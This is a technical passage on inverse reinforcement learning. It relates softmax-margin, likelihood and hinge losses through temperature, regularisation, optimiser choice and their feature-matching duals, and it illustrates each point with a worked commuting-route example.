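Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. If $w$ minimises the original objective, $aw$ minimises the new one, and both rank all routes in the same order. They also predict the same probabilities if each divides the rewards by its own temperature. In the example with three commuting routes, the softmax-margin loss falls from 1.680 at $w=(0.5,\,2)$ with $T=c=1$ to 0.840 at $w=(0.25,\,1)$ with $T=c=0.5$.

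Setting $a=1/T$ converts any positive temperature to a temperature of 1, with cost weight $c/T$ and regularisation strength $\lambda T$. These two numbers determine the learned reward up to its scale. Halving the temperature with $c$ and $\lambda$ fixed is therefore the same as doubling the cost weight and halving the regularisation. Martins and colleagues trained a parser with $T=1$, $c=3$ and again with $T=1/3$, $c=1$. Both settings have $c/T=3$, so for the same $\lambda$ they differ only in effective regularisation, by a factor of three. The values of $\lambda$ they tried were a factor of ten apart, so no run in one setting had the same $\lambda T$ as a run in the other.

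For the hinge loss, $c$ is 1 and $T$ goes to zero, so $c/T$ grows without limit and $\lambda T$ goes to zero, while their product stays equal to $\lambda$. Maximum margin planning is therefore the limit of softmax-margin training at a temperature of 1 as the cost weight grows and the regularisation weight shrinks in this way. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $T=0.01$, the three routes give $w=(1.05,\,3.03)$, compared with $(1,\,3)$ for the hinge loss. With $T=1$, $c=100$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the softmax-margin weights are a hundred times as large.

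### Cooling the plain likelihood

Without the cost, $c/T$ is zero at every temperature, and only $\lambda T$ remains. If there is no regulariser either, the identity reduces to

$$L_{T,0}(w)=T\,L_{1,0}(w/T),$$

and temperature does nothing except rescale the reward. Weights that minimise the likelihood loss at $T=1$ minimise it at any other temperature after multiplication by $T$, and the predicted probabilities don't change. Maximum entropy IRL in its basic form therefore loses nothing by fixing $T=1$. With a regulariser, lowering the temperature is just another way of lowering $\lambda$.

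The loss function converges to the perceptron loss as $T$ goes to zero. Chen and Welling (2016), in *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics*, study this limit for general probabilistic models and call its negative the "Tipi function", after the shape of its graph. The perceptron loss is piecewise linear, and doubling $w$ doubles it. Zero weights minimise it, and any positive $\lambda$ makes them the only minimiser. Lowering the temperature in maximum entropy IRL with a fixed regulariser therefore leads to the zero reward that both IRL methods were designed to avoid. The hinge loss does not have this problem because its required margins do not shrink with $w$.

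As the temperature falls, the learned weights shrink to zero, but their direction can have a useful limit, the same one that likelihood training approaches at a fixed temperature as its regulariser weakens. This follows from the scaling identity, by which the weights learned at temperature $T$ are $T$ times those learned at temperature 1 with regularisation $\lambda T$. In the three-route example with $\lambda=0.01$, the weights are $(3.33,\,3.33)$ at $T=1$ and $(0.072,\,0.072)$ at $T=0.01$. Divided by the temperature, each weight grows from 3.33 to 7.23, so the probability of route A rises from 0.933 to 0.999.

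### A maximum margin without a cost

That limit is a maximum-margin reward if the demonstrations are separable, meaning that some reward makes every demonstrated path strictly better than its alternatives. In that case the likelihood loss can come as close to zero as one likes, but no finite $w$ reaches zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the learned weights grow without bound. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that their direction converges to the unit vector $u$ with the largest minimum lead,

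$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \min_{i,\;y\ne y_i^*}\ u\cdot\big(\varphi(y_i^*)-\varphi(y)\big).$$

The proof compares two directions whose smallest leads are $m_1>m_2>0$, both scaled up to length $s$. At $T=1$ the loss on one demonstration is $\log(1+\sum_{y\ne y^*}e^{-s\,\ell_y})$, where $\ell_y$ is the lead over route $y$. If there are $N$ pairs of a demonstration and an alternative, the total loss in the first direction is at most $N e^{-s m_1}$. In the second direction it is at least $\tfrac12 e^{-s m_2}$, since at least one alternative has a lead of only $m_2$. The first direction therefore has the lower loss once

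$$s>\frac{\log(2N)}{m_1-m_2},$$

and the penalty can't reverse the order, because both vectors have the same length. The number of routes enters only through its logarithm. Even so, for a single trip with $2^{50}$ routes, $\log(2N)$ is about 35, so the weights may have to be very large before the smallest lead decides the matter.

Other losses have this property if they fall steeply enough. Rosset and colleagues require that, for every positive $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the loss at $(1-\varepsilon)m$ to the loss at $m$ grow without bound as the lead $m$ grows. The exponential tail of the likelihood meets this condition. A loss of $1/m$ does not, because the ratio stays at $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The hinge loss qualifies because it reaches zero at a finite lead. The penalty determines how the length of $w$ is measured, so penalising the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squares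 leads to the largest margin relative to that sum. Rosset and colleagues give each class its own weight vector, but the comparison above uses only differences in reward, so it also holds when all routes share one $w$.

Gradient descent finds the same direction with no regulariser at all, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed. With a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps have the form

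$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every demonstration a lead of at least 1 over every alternative. For almost all data sets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. The mechanism is visible in the gradient. Once the weights are large, the terms with the smallest leads dominate the sum of exponentials, and each further step adds almost nothing except their features.

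This convergence is very slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because, as the weights grew, the classifier assigned higher probability to its remaining wrong predictions. In reward learning, held-out log-likelihood can therefore get worse while the predicted best routes get better.

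### Equal margins and cost-scaled margins

One can get from a likelihood to a maximum margin either by adding the cost and lowering the temperature, or by weakening the regulariser on separable demonstrations. The two methods generally lead to different rewards, because only the first includes the cost in its margins.

Route A's lead is $w_1$ over B and $w_2$ over C. If A must lead both by 1, the shortest weight vector is $w=(1,\,1)$. Maximum margin planning requires a lead of 1 over B and 3 over C, so the shortest weight vector becomes $(1,\,3)$. Minimising the regularised hinge loss gives exactly $(1,\,3)$ for every $\lambda$ up to 0.25.

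Suppose the same driver later chooses between a toll road with features (0, 1) and toll-free back streets with features (1, 0). The weights $(1,\,1)$ make the two equally good, while $(1,\,3)$ favours the toll road by 2. The driver's trips contain no evidence on this trade-off, since the chosen route was better on both features. The preference for the toll road comes entirely from the analyst's decision to measure cost by the number of segments that differ. If every wrong route had a cost of 1, both approaches would give $(1,\,1)$.

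At a fixed positive temperature, softmax-margin training does not keep the cost-scaled margins as the regulariser weakens, even though its loss contains the cost. The cost only multiplies each alternative's exponential by the fixed factor $\exp(c\,\Delta(y,y^*)/T)$. This factor delays the point at which the smallest lead dominates the loss, but the exponentials of the growing leads eventually outweigh it.

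*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for classifiers. Like earlier work, it aimed to give rare classes larger margins. The earlier work had added constants to the scores inside the log-likelihood, but the paper shows that these constants do not affect the limiting direction when the data are separable. The proof requires only that the constants be bounded, so it extends to a cost that varies with both the route and the demonstration. In an experiment with 100 synthetic examples, a tenth of them from the rare class, classifiers trained with added constants eventually performed like an ordinary support vector machine.

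Multiplying the scores does change the limit. Kini and colleagues proved that a separate positive multiplier for each class leads to a support vector machine with unequal margins, and they found the same in experiments. For routes, the equivalent would be to divide A's lead over each alternative by that alternative's cost before exponentiating. The exponents for B and C would then be $-w_1$ and $-w_2/3$, and the limit would be $(1,\,3)$. On a road network, this loses much of the computational convenience of softmax-margin, because a lead divided by the cost of the whole route can't be split into separate terms for each segment.

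The three routes show where the added cost goes. The vector $(1,\,3)$ produces leads exactly equal to the costs, so

$$L_{T,c}(w)=L_{T,0}\big(w-c\,(1,\,3)\big).$$

Adding the cost shifts the likelihood loss by $c\,(1,\,3)$ without changing its shape. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) uses a similar equivalence for classifiers, in which training with added constants amounts to ordinary training followed by a shift in the biases. The shift is exact only if the features can reproduce the costs, and a single $w$ may not be able to do this for many demonstrations at once.

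Unregularised gradient descent on the softmax-margin loss, with $T=c=1$ and very small steps, gives approximately

$$w(t)\approx(1,\,1)\log t+(1,\,3),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The cost-scaled solution survives as the bounded remainder, and the equal-margin solution grows past it. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is about 1.14 at $t=10^6$, and it doesn't fall to 1.01 until $t$ is around $10^{86}$. In any real training run, then, the cost still affects the reward. Kini and colleagues likewise found that added constants could help before training had gone far past zero error. A small penalty on the weights had much the same effect as stopping early, at the point where unpenalised weights reached the same size.

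### Which limit comes first

The effects of temperature and regularisation can be read off from the condition for a minimum. For the three routes, setting the gradient of the regularised objective to zero gives $\lambda w_1=q(B)$ and $\lambda w_2=q(C)$, where $q$ is the cost-augmented distribution. Since $q(B)/q(A)=\exp((c-w_1)/T)$ and $q(C)/q(A)=\exp((3c-w_2)/T)$, the learned weights satisfy

$$w_1=c+T\log\frac{q(A)}{\lambda w_1},\qquad w_2=3c+T\log\frac{q(A)}{\lambda w_2}.$$

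With $c=1$ and $\lambda$ fixed below 0.25, the logarithmic terms vanish as $T$ goes to zero, leaving $(1,\,3)$. If $T$ is fixed instead and $\lambda$ goes to zero, the logarithmic terms grow without bound at the same leading rate, and the direction tends to $(1,\,1)$. The order of the limits therefore matters when both go to zero. Taking $T$ to zero before $\lambda$ gives $(1,\,3)$, and the reverse order gives $(1,\,1)$.

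The ratio $w_2/w_1$ at intermediate settings shows how slowly the regulariser acts:

| Temperature | $\lambda=10^{-2}$ | $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | $\lambda=10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 2.90 | 2.82 | 2.68 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The limiting weights depend on the size of $T\log(1/\lambda)$ relative to the cost. If $T$ and $\lambda$ go to zero together with this product tending to a constant $k$, the weights tend to $(1+k,\,3+k)$, so every ratio between 1 and 3 is a possible limit. For softmax-margin to behave like maximum margin planning, the temperature must be low and the regulariser must be strong enough to keep $T\log(1/\lambda)$ small. This agrees with the earlier bound on the distance between the soft and hard solutions, $\sqrt{2T\log|Y|/\lambda}$, which is uninformative when $\lambda$ vanishes faster than $T$.

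### Optimisers and step sizes

Without a regulariser, the optimiser determines which margin likelihood training maximises. Soudry and colleagues trained a small classifier for two million epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients, and it did not reach the Euclidean maximum margin. Adam's step formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reviews results in which a fixed positive constant eventually leads to the Euclidean maximum margin, while removing the constant leads to the maximum margin relative to the largest absolute weight. The constant has little influence until the gradients shrink to its size, which may be why the classifier was still far from the Euclidean solution.

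*From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) compares two optimisers for weights arranged in a matrix. In the limit, gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the square root of the sum of squared entries. Muon, which orthogonalises each update, maximises the margin relative to the matrix's largest singular value if the orthogonalisation is exact. So a researcher who fits a reward without an explicit regulariser still chooses an implicit one by choosing the optimiser. All these norms give the direction $(1,\,1)$ for the three routes, but they can give different directions when there are more features and alternatives.

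The same effect appears in reward learning for language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by applying a logistic loss to a difference in log-probabilities. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) approximates the model as linear in its parameters around their starting values. Under this approximation, if the preferences are separable, the direction of the parameter change converges to that of the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. This solution requires the same margin for every pair, whether the preferred answer was slightly or far better.

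The step size brings temperature back in another form. Take gradient descent on the likelihood loss at temperature 1 with step size $\eta$, and write $z=w/\eta$. By the scaling identity,

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z-\nabla L_{1,0}(\eta z)\ =\ z-\nabla L_{1/\eta,\,0}(z).$$

This is gradient descent with step size 1 at temperature $1/\eta$, so very large steps at an ordinary temperature are equivalent to ordinary steps near temperature zero. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) proves that, for two classes, the rescaled weights converge to those of the batch perceptron as the step size grows. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, extend the connection to any number of classes.

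In Musat and Boumal's limit, when several classes tie for the highest score, the update splits the correction equally among them. The algorithm can therefore leave $w=0$, even though that point minimises the perceptron loss. The three routes all tie at $w=0$, and the first update gives $z=(1/3,\,1/3)$. Route A is then strictly best, so the algorithm stops. For $n$ separable examples of length at most 1 with margin $\gamma$, Musat and Boumal show that it stops within about $4n/\gamma^2$ steps. With a large enough finite step size, ordinary gradient descent stays close to this algorithm for that many steps, and increasing the step size further can make its loss at the end of them as small as desired.

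A perceptron stops at the first weights that classify everything correctly, and these may not have the largest margin. But Musat and Boumal cite a proof that, for two classes, gradient descent with any fixed step size converges to the maximum-margin direction. As with temperature and regularisation, the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken.

### When the demonstrations conflict

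All the margin results without a cost rely on separable demonstrations. Suppose that in twenty trips the driver takes A sixteen times, B three times and C once. No reward makes each of these choices strictly best. The unregularised likelihood now has a finite minimiser, at which the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies:

$$w=T\,\big(\log\tfrac{16}{3},\ \log 16\big)\approx T\,(1.67,\ 2.77).$$

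Weakening the regulariser moves the weights towards this point but not past it, so they never grow large enough for the smallest lead to dominate. Their direction reflects how often the driver took each route, and temperature still changes only their scale.

Some weights can diverge even when trips conflict. If the driver takes A nine times in ten, B otherwise and C never, $w_1$ settles at $T\log 9$ while $w_2$ grows without limit as the regulariser vanishes. The direction of the weight vector tends to $(0,\,1)$, which gives A no lead over B. Rosset and colleagues expect separability to matter less as samples grow, though they call it a mild assumption when a model has very many features. Data from twenty-five taxi drivers, described by a handful of road features, are unlikely to be separable.

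At temperature zero, conflicting demonstrations also stop the perceptron from converging. Chen and Welling use this non-convergence as a method, called herding. Each step finds the path with the highest current reward, then adds the average demonstrated features to $w$ and subtracts the features of that path. In one small model with four possible outcomes, lowering the temperature at a fixed step size first made the weights alternate between two points, then four, then eight. Below a temperature of about 0.116, the weights no longer repeated. They stay bounded even at temperature zero, so the average features of the chosen paths converge to those of the demonstrations, with error proportional to one over the number of steps. On the twenty trips, herding would choose A in 80% of steps, B in 15% and C in 5%, the same frequencies that the likelihood predicts.

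## The dual problem: entropy and cost under matched features

Herding and likelihood training both reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, although herding uses a hard maximum and likelihood training uses a soft one. The dual problem of every loss in the softmax-margin family shows a similar connection to feature matching. The dual is an equivalent form of the training problem where we solve for a probability distribution over paths instead of a vector of reward weights.

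### From weights to a distribution

Let $p$ be any distribution over paths and $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ its Shannon entropy. As before, $s_y=w\cdot\varphi(y)+c\,\Delta(y,y^*)$ is the cost-augmented reward and $q$ the cost-augmented distribution. Then

$$\sum_y p(y)\,s_y+T\,H(p)=T\log\sum_y\exp(s_y/T)-T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\big(p(y)/q(y)\big)$, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Substituting $\log q(y)=s_y/T-\log\sum_{y'}\exp(s_{y'}/T)$ into it confirms the identity. Because the divergence is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, the left-hand side is largest at $p=q$, where it equals the soft maximum. The loss is therefore

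$$L_{T,c}(w)=\max_p\Big[w\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\varphi(y^*)\big)+c\,\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]+T\,H(p)\Big].$$

For the three commuting routes at $w=(0.5,\,2)$ and $T=c=1$, the expected reward under $q$ is 1.167 below route A's, the expected cost is 1.827 and the entropy is 1.020, so the softmax-margin loss is $-1.167+1.827+1.020=1.680$. Martins and colleagues use this form in an online algorithm whose step size is the loss divided by the squared length of its gradient, up to a cap. The numerator is a reward gap plus the cost of one wrong output for the hinge loss, and an expected reward gap plus the entropy for the likelihood.

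Training adds the penalty and minimises over $w$:

$$\min_w\max_p\Big[\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+w\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\varphi(y^*)\big)+c\,\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]+T\,H(p)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is convex in $w$ and concave in $p$. With finitely many paths, the minimax theorem allows the minimum and the maximum to change places, which is also why some researchers describe reward learning as a game between a reward and a policy. Once $p$ is fixed, only the first two terms contain $w$. Setting their derivative to zero gives

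$$w=\frac{\varphi(y^*)-\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]}{\lambda}.$$

The reward weights are the feature mismatch divided by the regularisation strength. Substituting them back leaves the dual problem:

$$\max_p\ \ T\,H(p)+c\,\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big\|\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\varphi(y^*)\big\|^2.$$

Hazan and Urtasun (2010), in *Approximated Structured Prediction for Learning Large Scale Graphical Models*, reach the same problem by another route. They give each path's reward its own variable, constrain that variable to equal $w\cdot\varphi(y)$, and attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint. The multipliers turn out to be the probabilities $p(y)$. (One term in their printed proof has the wrong sign. The dual objective is unaffected because it squares the mismatch, but anyone who recovers $w$ from that line will get it with the sign reversed.)

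Their version also allows other penalties on the weights, which measure the mismatch differently. For example, if the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute weights, the quadratic term disappears from the dual and each feature may differ from its target by at most $\lambda$.

With $n$ demonstrations there is one distribution $p_i$ for each, and the weights become

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\varphi(y_i^*)-\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\varphi]\big).$$

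The dual depends only on the average mismatch, so the expected features under an individual $p_i$ can be far from those of its own trip. *Exponentiated Gradient Algorithms for Conditional Random Fields and Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Collins, Globerson and colleagues, 2008) gives the duals for the likelihood and the hinge, and an algorithm that solves either one. The algorithm multiplies each probability by an exponential of the dual objective's gradient, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The paper's bound on the number of updates needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for the hinge but only to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the likelihood, whose dual gains curvature from the entropy. The hinge dual can have several optimal distributions, although they all give the same $w$.

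For the three routes, the feature mismatch in the recovery formula is $(p(B),\,p(C))$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the hinge dual puts probability 0.01 on B, 0.03 on C and the remaining 0.96 on A, which gives $w=(1,\,3)$. In general, this solution requires $\lambda$ on B and $3\lambda$ on C, a total of $4\lambda$, so it holds only for $\lambda$ up to 0.25. The likelihood dual at $T=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$ puts 0.033 on each of B and C, which gives $w=(3.33,\,3.33)$.

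### What each loss selects

The last term of the dual is the same for every loss in the family. It favors distributions whose expected features are close to the demonstrated ones, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero it becomes the exact feature-matching constraint. The first two terms determine which of the distributions that match, or nearly match, is optimal.

When $c=0$, only the entropy remains, and the likelihood selects the most random distribution, as in the entropy problem that Ziebart and colleagues started from. The hinge, with $T=0$ and $c=1$, keeps only the expected cost and selects the distribution that differs most from the demonstration. Softmax-margin adds the two terms. Pletscher, Ong and Buhmann (2010) adopted this combination as their training principle in *Entropy and Margin Maximization for Structured Output Learning*. Hazan and colleagues conclude that conditional random fields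 and structured support vector machines "only differ by the selection rule" for their distributions.

The hinge loss selects the mixture of paths with the highest expected cost among those consistent with the demonstrated features. This is the mixture that differs most from the demonstrated behaviour, and the model is trained against it rather than to predict it. Under exact matching, its expected cost equals the lowest hinge loss that any weights can reach, because the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value.

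The perceptron loss has $T=c=0$, so it has no selection rule. Neither entropy nor cost pulls the distribution away from the demonstrated features, so the mismatch is zero and any penalty drives the weights to zero.

Softmax-margin has a second reading, as a maximum entropy method with a different starting point. Define a base distribution

$$p_0(y)=\frac{\exp(c\,\Delta(y,y^*)/T)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(c\,\Delta(y',y^*)/T)}.$$

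Writing out the divergence of $p$ from $p_0$ and rearranging gives

$$T\,H(p)+c\,\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]=-T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)+T\log\sum_y\exp(c\,\Delta(y,y^*)/T).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$. Softmax-margin therefore selects the distribution closest in KL divergence to the base distribution $p_0$ among those that match the features. When $c=0$, $p_0$ is uniform, and minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing entropy. Log-linear models often include a base distribution. *Stochastic Bound Majorization* (Choromanska and Jebara, 2013) defines conditional random fields with a positive factor $h(y)$ in front of each exponential, and softmax-margin is the case $h(y)=\exp(c\,\Delta(y,y^*)/T)$. The paper's training method uses an upper bound on the partition function that holds for any positive $h$, so the method also applies to softmax-margin.

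### Four routes with exact matching

In the example with three routes, only one distribution matches the features exactly, because only A has features (1, 1) and no mixture with B or C can reproduce them. The selection rule matters once we add a fourth route and less consistent drivers. Suppose the features again record whether a route avoids the toll and whether it keeps to main roads, and the demonstrated trips average $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The analyst measures every cost relative to one reference route, such as the one a navigation service recommends, so that the problem involves only a single distribution.

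Matching requires $p_1+p_3=\tfrac12$ for the first feature and $p_3+p_4=\tfrac12$ for the second. Since the probabilities add up to one, $p_2$ must equal $p_3$. Call this shared value $a$. Routes 1 and 4 then have probability $\tfrac12-a$ each, and $a$ can be anything from 0 to $\tfrac12$. The expected cost is

$$a+a+3\big(\tfrac12-a\big)=\tfrac32-a,$$

so the cost term favours a small $a$. The entropy has derivative $2\log\big((\tfrac12-a)/a\big)$, which is zero at $a=\tfrac14$. Setting the derivative of $T\,H+c\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ to zero gives

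$$\log\frac{\tfrac12-a}{a}=\frac{c}{2T},\qquad a=\frac{1}{2\,(1+e^{c/2T})}.$$

At $T=c=1$ this is 0.189, and as $T$ goes to zero it falls to the hinge's value of 0.

| Route | Features | Cost | Log-likelihood | Softmax-margin | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
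| Expected cost | | | 1.25 | 1.311 | 1.5 |

The reference route gains probability under softmax-margin although its cost is zero. When probability moves to route 4, only route 1 can balance it to keep the features matched. The base distribution alone would put 0.757 on route 4 and 0.038 on route 1.

In this limit, the weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints, and the log-ratios of the probabilities determine them. Dividing the mismatch by $\lambda$ can't recover them, since both are zero. For softmax-margin, comparing routes 1 and 2 gives $w_1-1=\log(0.311/0.189)=0.5$, and comparing routes 4 and 2 gives $w_2+2=0.5$, so $w=(1.5,\,-1.5)$. The likelihood gives $w=(0,\,0)$. The minimisers of the unregularised hinge form a segment from $(1,\,-2)$ to $(2,\,-1)$. A vanishing penalty selects the shortest of these, which is again $(1.5,\,-1.5)$.

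Softmax-margin and the hinge thus select different distributions but learn the same reward, which does not depend on temperature here. When the softmax-margin model predicts new trips at $T=1$ without the cost, route 1 has probability 0.668 and the expected features are (0.818, 0.182) instead of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

This preference comes from using a single reference route. Suppose instead that the average features came from one trip on route 1 and one on route 4, and that each trip had its own cost function, with costs of 3, 1, 1 and 0 when measured from route 4. The hinge dual would then pair each trip with the other trip's route. The average features would still match, and all three losses would learn zero weights.

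### Whether maximum entropy is unbiased

Surveys often present margin methods as biased and maximum entropy methods as unbiased. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), margin methods "introduce a bias into the learned reward function", and researchers use maximum entropy to avoid this bias. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same criticism of Abbeel and Ng's margin method. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls its entropy solution "the least biased explanation of the data", and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes maximum entropy as matching the features "while making no other assumptions".

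The contrast is less sharp in the dual. Both families use the same matching condition, a resemblance that Gammelli and colleagues note in a footnote. Both also need a further rule, because matching alone does not determine $a$. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes maximum entropy more neutrally, as a way to choose among distributions that match the demonstrator's features.

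The entropy rule also relies on assumptions. It favours the distribution closest to uniform over paths, and what counts as a separate path depends on how the map divides the roads. Suppose route 2 passes a square that drivers can go round on either side, with no difference in features. The map now contains five paths, and maximising entropy raises $a$ from 0.25 to 0.293. The learned weights move from $(0,\,0)$ to $(0.35,\,0.35)$, although the demonstrated average has not changed. Both features now appear attractive, because an indifferent driver would use the two versions of route 2 more often than the trips suggest. The hinge result stays the same, because duplicates don't change a maximum.

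The complaint about margins still has some merit. The cost is an extra input that the analyst chooses, and in the four-route example it creates a preference, absent from the average features, for avoiding the toll. Entropy needs no such input once the set of paths is fixed, so it is a reasonable default when the analyst has no particular errors to avoid, though that does not make it unbiased.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "bias" in narrower senses that are easier to check. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL normalises probabilities separately at each decision, so a path with fewer branches gets a higher probability than another with the same total reward, an effect called label bias. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this by normalising over whole paths, but it is biased towards risk when actions have random outcomes. The review also cites Ramachandran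 and Amir's finding that Ng and Russell's margin method from 2000 amounts to assuming a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, and hence a sparse reward. But that assumption comes from the method's penalty on the absolute values of rewards, which can also be added to a likelihood.

### Entropy over weights instead of paths

A maximum entropy argument can even lead to a margin method. Zhu and Xing (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Discrimination Markov Networks*, learn a distribution $p(w)$ over reward weights, where Ziebart and colleagues learn a single $w$ and a distribution over paths. Starting from a prior $p_0(w)$, they solve

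$$\min_{p(w),\,\zeta\ge0}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w)\,\|\,p_0(w)\big)+C\sum_i\zeta_i$$

subject to the margin constraints holding on average over $p(w)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w)}[w]\cdot\big(\varphi(y_i^*)-\varphi(y)\big)\ \ge\ \Delta(y,y_i^*)-\zeta_i\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } y\ne y_i^*.$$

Here $C$ sets the penalty on slack. With a uniform prior, minimising the divergence means maximising the entropy of the weights. Zhu and Xing justify the principle as a preference for the distribution with "minimum assumptions" among those that satisfy the constraints. Others justify maximum entropy IRL in much the same way.

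If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the result is the ordinary maximum-margin solution. The constraints depend on $p(w)$ only through its mean $\mu$, and the distribution with mean $\mu$ closest to the prior is a normal distribution with the same spread. Its divergence from the prior is $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$, so the problem becomes

$$\min_{\mu,\,\zeta\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|\mu\|^2+C\sum_i\zeta_i$$

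under the usual margin constraints on $\mu$. This is the structured support vector machine, and with paths as outputs it is maximum margin planning with a linear penalty on slack. Predictions agree too, because Zhu and Xing choose the output with the highest reward averaged over $p(w)$, and with linear rewards that average is $\mu\cdot\varphi(y)$.

The shared name can cause confusion. Zhu and Xing's method fits the description "a search for a distribution over reward functions", which is often applied to maximum entropy IRL. Entropy over paths softens the maximum in the loss, while divergence over weights acts as the regulariser and leaves the hinge unchanged.

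Changing the prior therefore changes the penalty on the weights. With a Laplace prior, Zhu and Xing get a margin method that shrinks small weights strongly towards zero and large ones much less, which helps when many features are irrelevant. In their experiments on synthetic data, handwriting recognition and web data extraction, this method mostly outperformed the standard margin method and conditional random fields with several penalties, though sometimes it only matched them approximately.

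## Computing the losses by soft and hard planning

Every loss in the softmax-margin family contains a sum or a maximum over all paths, and a road network has too many paths to list. If reward and cost both add up step by step, dynamic programming can still compute the sum or maximum exactly. It works backwards from the destination and stores one number per state, so it doesn't repeat the computation for an ending that several paths share.

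Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\Delta(s,a)$ for the cost of that step, for example 1 if the driver did not use the road segment and 0 otherwise. Every action here leads to one certain next state, $s'$. Define the soft value $V(s)$ as $T$ times the logarithm of a sum over all paths from $s$ to the destination, where each path contributes the exponential of its reward plus $c$ times its cost, divided by $T$. Now group these paths by their first action. Within a group, the first step is a common factor and the rest of the sum is $\exp(V(s')/T)$. Hence

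$$V(s)=T\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+c\,\Delta(s,a)+V(s')}{T}\Big),\qquad V(\text{destination})=0.$$

This update is called a soft backup. At the origin $s_0$, it gives the cost-augmented log-partition function, so the loss is $V(s_0)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*)$. On a network without loops, a single pass from the destination back to the origin computes this value. If every route passes through fifty junctions with two roads out of each, there are $2^{50}$ routes, but the pass sums only a hundred exponentials.

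The three commuting routes can serve as a check. Suppose A and B share a main road from home to a junction, where the driver chooses between a free road and a toll road, while C leaves home by three back streets. With $w=(0.5,\,2)$, the main road has reward 2, the free road 0.5 and the toll road 0, with cost 1 for the toll road. The back streets together have reward 0.5 and cost 3. At $T=c=1$,

$$V(\text{junction})=\log\big(e^{0.5}+e^{1}\big)=1.474,\qquad V(\text{home})=\log\big(e^{2+1.474}+e^{0.5+3}\big)=4.180.$$

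Subtracting A's reward of 2.5 gives 1.680, the softmax-margin loss found earlier by listing the routes.

### Expected features from a forward pass

The values also determine how the cost-augmented distribution $q$ behaves at each state. It takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+c\,\Delta(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)}{T}\Big).$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every intermediate value and leaves exactly $q(y)$. In the example, the driver takes the main road with probability 0.494 and then the free road with probability 0.378, so route A has probability 0.186, as before.

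A forward pass from the origin then computes $D(s)$, the expected number of visits to each state. Each state passes its visits on to its successors in proportion to $\pi$. The expected features are

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\varphi]=\sum_{s,a}D(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\varphi(s,a),$$

and subtracting the demonstrated features gives the gradient of the loss.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the same expectations by multiplying a sum over all beginnings of a path by a sum over all its endings. They report that the published algorithms for maximum entropy IRL only approximated these quantities, which Ziebart confirmed, and they trace the error to a heuristic for random transitions. In their experiments, computing the quantities exactly led to better learned rewards. When paths differ in length, their basic algorithm takes time quadratic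 in the length of the longest path, but padding makes this linear.

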